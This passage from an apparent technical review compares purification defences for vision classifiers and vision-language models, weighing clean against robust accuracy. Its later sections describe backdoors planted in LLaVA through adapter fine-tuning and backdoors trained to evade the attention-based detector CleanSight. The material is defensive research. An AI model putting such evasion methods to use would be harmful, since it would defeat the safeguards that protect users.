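In those experiments, more noise consistently lowered clean accuracy. With the CNN WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. On photographs of faces, raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points for recognising smiles but only 0.1 points for recognising glasses, perhaps because a smile depends on finer detail.

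High clean accuracy can also be a sign that a purifier does very little. In the test with glasses, a purifier that, like D-VAE, is based on a variational autoencoder left clean accuracy at 99.43% but robust accuracy at zero.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, found that DiffPure protects less well than its first tests suggested. Their attack took 200 steps and averaged over 20 random purifications at each step to counter DiffPure's randomness, which makes it hard to compute a good perturbation. This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% under the original attack. The measurements of clean accuracy are unaffected because they involve no attack.

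They also propose ADBM, a purifier that removes more of an attack than DiffPure at the same noise level. DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained to restore noisy versions of clean photographs, and it relies on added noise to make attacked photographs look like those. ADBM trains the model to start from a noisy attacked photograph and remove both the noise and the attack. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 53.5%, averaged over three kinds of attack. Clean accuracy was 91.9% with ADBM and 92.5% with DiffPure, compared with 97.02% for the unprotected CNN.

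The denoising procedure also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues kept the added noise constant and reduced the denoising steps from 100 to 5. With DiffPure's usual procedure, clean accuracy fell from 90.49% to 68.75%. With DDIM, which adds no fresh noise during denoising, it fell only from 93.50% to 92.38%. A comparison between a ViT and a CNN would therefore need to use the same noise level, denoising procedure and number of steps.

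### Lost detail and altered colours

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, examined how diffusion purification changes unattacked photographs. On ImageNet, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the originals and DiffPure's versions was 25.50 decibels, which is a typical error of about 14 brightness levels per pixel. Their example images show changes in the texture of a kiwi fruit, bread and a strawberry.

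They compared DiffPure with MAEP, a purifier of their own that does not use diffusion. During training, MAEP receives an attacked image with half of its small patches hidden and learns to reproduce the whole clean image. It reached 34.80 decibels, or an error of about 5 levels. The smaller change went with a smaller loss of accuracy:

| Dataset | Classifier | No purifier | DiffPure | MAEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
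| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 88.15% | 92.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.66% | 61.98% | 73.67% |

DiffPure lowered this CNN's accuracy by 6.6 points with 10 classes and 19.7 points with 100, although both datasets contain 32-pixel photographs. Distinguishing 100 classes probably requires more of the detail that purification changes. A 20-point drop in a ViT's accuracy after purification would not by itself support the claim about attention, because a CNN can lose about as much.

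Chen and Lu also report that diffusion methods lower ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet by around 10 points. This figure is uncertain because they took the result for DiffPure, 70.01%, from another paper and compared it with a ResNet50 that scores 80.85%. If the other paper used PyTorch's older ResNet50, which scores 76.13%, the drop was about 6 points.

Chen and Lu attribute the losses to a difference in training. Classifiers often train with data augmentation, such as altered colours and rotations, but diffusion models usually train without it so that they produce natural-looking pictures. A diffusion purifier may therefore make an unusual photograph look more like the ordinary ones it trained on, even when the classifier would have recognised the original. In support of this, they recoloured ImageNet photographs and found that three diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as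 MAEP.

### ViTs and CNNs behind the same purifier

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on ImageNet as a preprocessing step for two CNNs and a ViT, using the same noise level for all three. They used AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy with DiffPure | Robust accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 67.79% | 40.93% |
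| WideResNet-50-2 | CNN | 71.16% | 44.39% |
| DeiT-S | ViT | 73.63% | 43.18% |

DeiT-S had the highest clean accuracy after purification, but the claim is about how much accuracy was lost, and the paper does not report the three networks' accuracy without purification. ResNet-50 lost 8.3 points if Nie and colleagues used PyTorch's older version, or 13.1 points if they used the newer one.

DeiT-S could have lost more than 8.3 points only if its accuracy without purification was about 82%. Shao and colleagues measured 77.7% for DeiT-S, and Lovisotto and colleagues measured 82.0% for the much larger DeiT-B. If DeiT-S started between 77.7% and 80%, it lost 4 to 6 points. So purification almost certainly lowered the accuracy of DeiT-S less than that of ResNet-50. The same calculation for WideResNet-50-2 would require its accuracy without purification.

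With the purifier in place, accuracy was 30.5 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones for DeiT-S, a ViT, and about 27 points lower for each CNN. This difference between the models is small compared with the uncertainty, because Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images. Stronger attacks, like those Li and colleagues used, might also change the ranking.

The larger advantage that Nie and colleagues report for DiffPure on the ViT is its lead over adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. This lead was 7.7 points for DeiT-S and 3.0 for ResNet-50. Much of the difference arises because adversarial training did worse on DeiT-S (35.5%) than on ResNet-50 (37.9%).

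Shao and colleagues made a similar comparison without a diffusion model. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 of 255 levels), close to the amount DiffPure adds on ImageNet. A smaller neural network then removed it in one pass.

ViT-S/16 scored 5.0% on the noisy images and 64.84% after denoising, which is 12.8 points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The paper gives a single figure of 47.78% for ResNet50 and ResNet18 after denoising. This is 22 points below ResNet18's normal accuracy and about 30 below ResNet50's, so the ViT lost much less by either comparison.

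Two features of the experiment could have favoured the ViT. Each classifier had its own denoiser, trained to preserve that classifier's predictions, and Shao and colleagues found it harder to train one for the ResNets. ViT-S/16 was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. But pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, because DeiT-S, which was trained only on the main ImageNet dataset, did even better in a related test.

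That test used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the next one $p_B$, the guaranteed size is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, *R* is about 0.27. The more consistently a network labels the denoised copies, the larger the guarantee. The table gives the share of photographs that each network labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated size.

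| Network | Type | *R* = 0.1 | *R* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S/16 | Plain ViT | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | Plain ViT | 59.4% | 39.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Hybrid | 40.4% | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 45.8% | 26.8% |

Both plain ViTs did better than both CNNs, and the hybrid did worse than either CNN at the smaller size. This is almost the reverse of the order in the JPEG experiment, where the hybrids recovered well and the plain ViTs hardly recovered at all. A network can tolerate the damage a purifier does to a photograph but still gain little if the purifier leaves the attack in place.

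Li and colleagues also used ADBM to purify inputs to a ViT. A purifier trained with attacks on a CNN protected the ViT about as well as one trained with attacks on the ViT itself, so the two kinds of network apparently do not need different kinds of restoration.

### Text and product photographs in vision-language models

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, studied purifiers that process images before they reach Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model whose image encoder uses patch tokens. In one task, the model chose a product from five photographs on a web-shop page. In the other, TextVQA, it answered questions about photographs containing text.

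Lin and colleagues' main purifier was Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to regions where the image encoder responds strongly. It normally shrinks the input to 256×256 pixels, the diffusion model's input size. They also built a version that keeps the original size by purifying overlapping 256×256 tiles and rejoining them.

The web-shop task shows how the amount of noise affects such a model. The attacker changed one product photograph by up to 64 brightness levels without knowing which defence was in use. All the diffusion purifiers in the table worked at the original image size.

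| Defence | Drop in clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.048 | 1.5 points | 33.3% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.175 | 2.5 points | 75.0% |
| Diffusion, noise level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% |

A moderate amount of noise removed most of the attack's effect and lowered this model's clean accuracy by only a few points. Robust accuracy fell to 57.5% with Divide-and-Conquer and to 8.3% with JPEG when the attacker knew the defence.

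JPEG compression worked better against a fainter attack on TextVQA, which changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. It raised accuracy from 22.8% without a defence to 47.1% at quality 50 and 57.1% at quality 20. The poor results that Aldahdooh and colleagues found for plain ViTs therefore do not extend to every patch-based model, although the attack and the compression level differed.

The largest loss of clean accuracy was also on TextVQA. Divide-and-Conquer lowered accuracy there by 4.0 points with tiles and by 35.7 points when it shrank the photograph. The two figures are not quite comparable, because purification is random and Lin and colleagues took the most common answer from 20 attempts with tiles but from 8 with shrinking. When they instead averaged the scores of 4 attempts with tiles, the drop was 10.8 points, so shrinking still accounts for most of the gap. On 1,000 further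 questions, the drops were 5.9 points with tiles and 41.5 points with shrinking.

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to small text. Shrinking a photograph 1,024 pixels wide can reduce a letter from 20 pixels tall to 5, which may be too few to read. To locate the damage, they also purified only part of each photograph, this time with a fixed noise level and no shrinking. Accuracy fell about as much when they purified only the tiles with text as when they purified all of them, and it did not change measurably when they purified everything except the text.

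This result counts against an explanation based on relations between patches. Purifying the surroundings changes how the text patches relate to the rest of the photograph, so it should have caused some loss if the model depended heavily on those relations. The loss seems to come from damage inside the patches that contain the answer. Lin and colleagues did not test a CNN on these questions, but shrinking the text would remove the same information for any network.

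DiffPure similarly lowered the TextVQA accuracy of an older vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 37.1% to 20.9%. Lin and colleagues cite this result from the developers of DiffCAP, a purifier that chooses its noise level by monitoring how the encoder's output changes. When Lin and colleagues ran DiffCAP with Qwen3-VL-8B, it caused no measurable loss on TextVQA, but accuracy on the attacked web-shop pages was only 30.0%.

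## Purification that uses the relations between patches

Unlike blurring, compression and diffusion purification, several newer defences use the relations between an image's patches, or the attention weights that reflect them, to find an attack or repair its damage. *AMRM-Pure* and BDMAE use a masked autoencoder (MAE), a Transformer trained to rebuild hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. *STRAP-ViT*, CleanSight and PurMM work inside the attacked model and alter or remove suspicious tokens.

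### How an attack spoils the reconstruction

A masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts an image into patches and hides some of them at random. Its encoder turns the visible patches into tokens, and its decoder uses self-attention to predict the pixels of the hidden patches. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. To keep this error low, the model has to learn which visible patches help predict a hidden one.

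Dou and colleagues found that a barely visible attack disrupts this process. In one ImageNet photograph, the hidden patch showed a hole in a piece of tape. Before the attack, the decoder attended mostly to a patch with a similar hole and to the patches nearby. After the attack, it attended to distant patches with quite different colours and shapes.

"Attention matrix variation" (AMV) is the difference between the attention tables for the attacked and the clean image. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs with half the patches hidden, AMV rose sharply under very weak attacks and more slowly as the attacks grew stronger, as did the reconstruction error. MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from partly hidden images, was just as sensitive. Its AMV jumped when the attack changed pixels by a single brightness level out of 255.

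In this account, the attack breaks relations between patches and purification restores them. But Dou and colleagues measured attention in the reconstruction model. Every classifier they protected was a CNN with no attention weights, so their results do not show how attacks or purification affect attention in a ViT classifier.

### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem gives a minimum for the change in attention. Let $\delta_t$ be the change that the attack causes in the tokens entering layer *t*, and let $Q$, $K$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be that layer's queries, keys and the matrices that produce them. Then

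$$\lVert A_{\text{adv}}^t - A^t\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \gamma\left\lVert\left[(Y-BQ^t)^\top W_Q^t + (Y-BK^t)^\top W_K^t\right]\delta_t\right\rVert_2$$

where $B$ and $Y$ are sums that come from approximating the softmax with random vectors, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor that depends on the size of the queries and keys. In words, attention changes by at least some multiple of the change in the tokens.

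Dou and colleagues do not estimate that multiple, so the theorem does not show that a small change in the tokens causes a large change in attention. The proof also keeps only the first-order terms and, in its last step, replaces "approximately equal" with "at least". Its approximation of the softmax leaves out the normalisation, which cancels any change common to all keys. The result is better read as a rough estimate for small changes than as a guaranteed minimum.

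The second theorem links attention to the reconstruction error. For *N* images and a decoder with *T* layers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{1}{2NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[H C_A\left\lVert A_{\text{adv},i,t}-A_{i,t}\right\rVert^2 - c_{\text{rec}}\right]$$

The error on attacked images is at least half the error on clean images, plus a multiple of the squared change in attention, minus a constant. $H$ relates the change in single layers to the change in the whole decoder, $C_A$ relates attention to the decoder's output, and $c_{\text{rec}}$ accounts for imperfect reconstruction.

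The strength of the theorem's bound depends on the three constants, none of which the paper estimates. Suppose the clean error is 0.10 and the average squared change in attention is 1. If $HC_A$ is 0.2 and $c_{\text{rec}}$ is 0.02, the error under attack must be at least 0.14. If $HC_A$ is instead 0.02, the minimum falls to 0.05, so the theorem would not rule out an attack that improves the reconstruction. The proof also has a gap, because the assumption that introduces $H$ gives an upper bound on the overall change in attention, but the argument needs a lower bound.

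The defence relies on the theorem in reverse, assuming that if the reconstruction error is low, the change in attention cannot be very large. The algebra supports this less well than the measurements do, in which AMV and the reconstruction error fell together during purification on all three datasets.

### Purifying by lowering the reconstruction error

A defender cannot minimise AMV directly, because that would require the clean image. AMRM-Pure lowers the reconstruction error instead, by changing the attacked image in small steps:

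$$x^{s} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\right),\ \eta\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by λ in the direction that reduces the error, and the clipping keeps the changes within the limit η. The procedure is the same as in the PGD attack, but it makes the image easier to reconstruct instead of harder to classify. On CIFAR-10 it takes 150 steps with an MAE and 25 with MaskDiT.

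Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned the reconstruction models on attacked images so that the classifier would label the purified versions correctly. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-101 |
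|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | | 92.50% / 42.20% | 77.51% / 30.15% |
| AMRM-Pure with MAE | 88.57% / 40.53% | 89.66% / 42.21% | 67.53% / 24.75% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 92.03% / 50.57% | 94.91% / 52.07% | 75.52% / 32.29% |
| Fine-tuned, with MAE | 90.09% / 45.15% | 91.07% / 47.92% | 78.85% / 29.48% |
| Fine-tuned, with MaskDiT | 93.11% / 62.13% | 93.85% / 63.94% | 79.52% / 36.87% |

WideResNet-28-10 scored 96.75% on clean CIFAR-10 images without a purifier, and the four versions lowered that score by 3.6 to 8.2 points. The paper doesn't report ResNet-101's clean accuracy without a purifier. On ImageNet, both versions without fine-tuning had lower clean accuracy than DiffPure, and the plain MAE version was 10 points lower. Preserving relations between patches in the way this method does therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy.

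Part of the improvement in the last two rows comes from training on the classifier's mistakes, which need not involve patch relations. A fairer test used the same MaskDiT model to purify CIFAR-10 images in two ways. Adding noise and removing it, as DiffPure does, gave a robust accuracy of 42.99%. Lowering the reconstruction error instead raised robust accuracy to 50.57% and clean accuracy slightly. Because the generative model was the same, the difference comes from the purification procedure.

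It is less certain whether attention is the reason. When Dou and colleagues replaced the MAE with Context Encoders, a CNN that fills in hidden regions, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 40.53% to 6.75%. They conclude that the mechanism does not transfer to CNNs. But the two models differ in more than their use of attention, and the CNN may reconstruct images less well.

### Replacing or altering suspicious patches

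AMRM-Pure can change every pixel, whereas BDMAE, which Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mask and Restore*, is designed to replace only the patches that contain a backdoor trigger. BDMAE needs only the labels that the classifier returns, not access to its internals.

BDMAE hides 75% of the patches at random, uses an MAE to rebuild them, and repeats this 25 times with different patches hidden. A trigger is mostly unrelated to the rest of the image, so the MAE is unlikely to reproduce it from the surrounding patches. BDMAE gives each patch one score for how poorly the rebuilt version matches the original and another for how often the predicted label changed when the patch was hidden.

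These scores are noisy, so BDMAE refines them in ten rounds. In each round it hides a group of suspicious patches, favouring neighbours because most triggers form a connected shape. If the label changes, BDMAE raises the scores of the hidden patches and lowers those of the other suspicious patches; otherwise it does the reverse. Finally, the MAE rebuilds the patches with the highest scores, up to a quarter of the image, and the rest keep their original pixels.

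The next table shows average accuracy with the larger of two MAEs. The last three datasets are subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, BDMAE | Clean, strong blur | Attacked, BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 63.6% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet10 | 89.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
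| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, while strong blur lowered it by 30. On ImageNet100, BDMAE lowered it by 12.8 points, twice as much as blur did, although blur left the attack working on a third of the images. With BDMAE, accuracy on ImageNet100 was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, probably because the high scores in an attacked image fall on the trigger, while those in a clean photograph fall on real detail that the MAE could not predict. Sun and colleagues note that mismatches between the original and the rebuilt image tend to be larger in detailed photographs.

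All the classifiers in these tests were CNNs, and BDMAE is designed for local triggers. Fragmented triggers that vary from image to image were harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, one such attack still succeeded on 13.0% of images after purification, down from 98.4%.

*STRAP-ViT* protects a ViT directly against adversarial patches. After the model has turned the image into tokens, the defence converts each token into a list of probabilities *p* with a softmax and compares it with the average list *q* for the same position in clean images. The measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

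$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \mathcal{H}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{H}(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{H}(q)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. For lists of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) it is about 0.10, and its square root is 0.32.

The defence then alters the most unusual of the 196 tokens, with a minimum of 2 to 8 depending on the setting. It uses a random combination of three operations, in random order: shrinking extreme values, pulling the token towards a fixed point and applying another softmax. It compares each token with a clean reference rather than with its neighbours, so it leaves most patch relations alone but does not repair any.

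On clean ImageNet images, ViT-B/16 scored 80.5% without the defence and 80.1% with it. A 40×40-pixel adversarial patch reduced accuracy to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%. The paper describes its robust accuracy as within 2–3% of the clean baseline. This holds for most of the results, but accuracy was 4.4 points below the baseline for one attack with a 50×50 patch and 7.1 points below with five small patches.

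These figures may be unreliable. One table lists an accuracy of 100.3%, and three of the four results for attacks with several patches are identical to those for a different attack. The settings are also unclear. The defence is supposed to alter enough tokens to cover half of the adversarial patch, but the test with two 40×40 patches used a minimum of four tokens. Four tokens cover 1,024 pixels, less than a third of the 3,200 pixels under attack.

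### Removing tokens that draw abnormal attention

In a vision-language model, a backdoor trigger can draw attention away from the user's question. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. They planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B by fine-tuning the adapter, the small network that passes image tokens to the language model, and left the image encoder, a ViT, unchanged. They therefore measured the language model's attention to image and text tokens, not the attention between patches inside the ViT.

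Altering the pixels of triggered images barely reduced the attack's success, although the same approach worked against a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data. When Zhang and colleagues instead spread the language model's attention evenly over all image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the image. This is direct evidence that the backdoor acts through attention, and in this case disrupting attention helps the defender.

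CleanSight, their defence, compares the attention that goes to the image with the attention that goes to the prompt. For head *h* in layer $\ell$, with *q* as the most recent token, it computes

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{q,j}^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{q,j}^{\ell,h}}$$

CleanSight collects these ratios from every head in layers 10 to 12, where the model begins to combine image and text, and measures how far they are from the averages for 200 clean examples. If the distance exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight removes every image token that receives more than a small amount of attention from any head. It removes a token by adding a large negative number to its score before the softmax in all later layers.

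Choosing the right tokens is essential, since the attacks still succeeded on almost every image after 90% of the image tokens were removed at random. The detection step also matters, because pruning every input without checking it first lowered the score on clean questions by about 9 to 14 points.

PurMM, from Jiang, Liang and colleagues, uses a similar idea without a detection step. In each layer of the language model, it measures the average attention that each image token receives, sorts the tokens into groups and marks the group with the highest average. Backdoors affected attention mainly in the deeper layers, so a token stays marked only if it lies within one position of a token marked in the deeper half of the model. PurMM then sets the tokens that are still marked to zero, and the model answers again. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, this raised LLaVA's accuracy on triggered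 images from 0.35% to 83.94%, while DiffPure reached 17.75%.

### Clean accuracy in side-by-side tests

Zhang and colleagues compared CleanSight with several defences that alter pixels. ZIP blurs the image and removes its colour, then restores it with a diffusion model. SampDetox adds light noise everywhere and heavy noise to suspicious regions before denoising. The table shows the change in their scores on clean images, in points, and the attack success rate that remained, both averaged over six backdoors and two sets of questions about images.

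| Defence | Acts on | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Whole image | −10.3 / 99.6% | −5.6 / 99.7% |
| ZIP | Whole image | −0.2 / 71.3% | −18.0 / 67.5% |
| SampDetox | Whole image, some regions more | +0.1 / 97.5% | −17.1 / 93.7% |
| BDMAE | Chosen patches | −27.3 / 92.4% | −11.0 / 85.0% |
| CleanSight | Attention | +1.2 / 0.5% | −4.5 / 1.2% |

Pixel-level purification only partly removed the backdoors. The main exception was ZIP's performance against WaNet, which slightly warps the image. ZIP reduced WaNet's success rate to 7% or less on all four datasets in the study. BDMAE did badly on both measures, but Zhang and colleagues could use only half of its scoring method because the other half needs class labels.

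CleanSight's average gain on VQAv2 comes from one backdoored model that answered clean questions unusually badly until a defence was applied. Excluding that model, CleanSight's average change is −0.9 points and ZIP's is −2.1. On OKVQA, CleanSight lowered the clean score of one backdoored model by 13 points.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ScienceQA with LLaVA and InternVL, another vision-language model. This table gives the drop in clean accuracy and the remaining attack success rate.

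| Defence | Acts on | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Whole image | 8.7 points / 80.8% | 11.3 points / 79.9% |
| ZIP | Whole image | 13.7 points / 74.9% | 23.3 points / 72.4% |
| SampDetox | Whole image, some regions more | 4.2 points / 92.2% | 4.9 points / 89.2% |
| Zeroing 20% of tokens at random | Random tokens | 2.9 points / 99.2% | 2.7 points / 97.1% |
| PurMM | Attention | 2.6 points / 0.8% | 7.6 points / 8.5% |

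With LLaVA, removing the tokens that drew the most attention lowered clean accuracy about as much as removing a random fifth of the tokens. With InternVL, it lowered accuracy almost three times as much, and more than SampDetox did. Tokens that attract attention in a clean image are often the ones that matter for the answer. On InternVL's image captions, DiffPure left a lower attack success rate than PurMM, 22.4% against 27.3%, but damaged the captions far more.

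In both comparisons, methods that act on attention usually preserved more clean accuracy than methods that regenerate the whole image. Neither comparison included a CNN or measured damage to the patches separately from damage to the relations between them. Methods that act on chosen patches had the least consistent results. *STRAP-ViT* lost almost no clean accuracy on ViT-B/16, while BDMAE lost a lot on detailed photographs.

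### Attackers who know the defence

Dou and colleagues' main attack was adaptive, meaning it was designed with knowledge of the defence. They used the 200-step attack that Li and colleagues had tried on DiffPure, and this attack follows the gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. The fine-tuned MaskDiT version kept 62.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, compared with 85.41% under one that only approximates the purifier's gradients and 93.27% under one without access to the system's internals.

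They also looked for images that fool the classifier and are easy to reconstruct, since AMRM-Pure should change such images little. The two aims conflicted because strong attacks raised the reconstruction error. The attack that combined them did less damage than the main one.

For *STRAP-ViT*, the adaptive attacker trained the patch to remain effective after all three kinds of alteration while keeping its divergence below the highest value found in clean tokens. The paper gives no detailed results for this attack but reports that accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, compared with 2–3% for ordinary attacks.

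Zhang and colleagues trained backdoors to evade CleanSight in three ways: keeping the ratio of image to text attention low, keeping the distance from clean examples small, and spreading attention evenly over the image. None of these attacks succeeded on more than 7.4% of images once CleanSight was in place. Some of the backdoors had already weakened in training, including one whose success rate fell from nearly 100% to 52.7% before any defence was applied.

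Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM only against images with two or three triggers, and these attacks succeeded at most 3.57% of the time. They did not test it against a backdoor trained to hide its effect on attention. That test is harder, and DetectViT failed it in one case.
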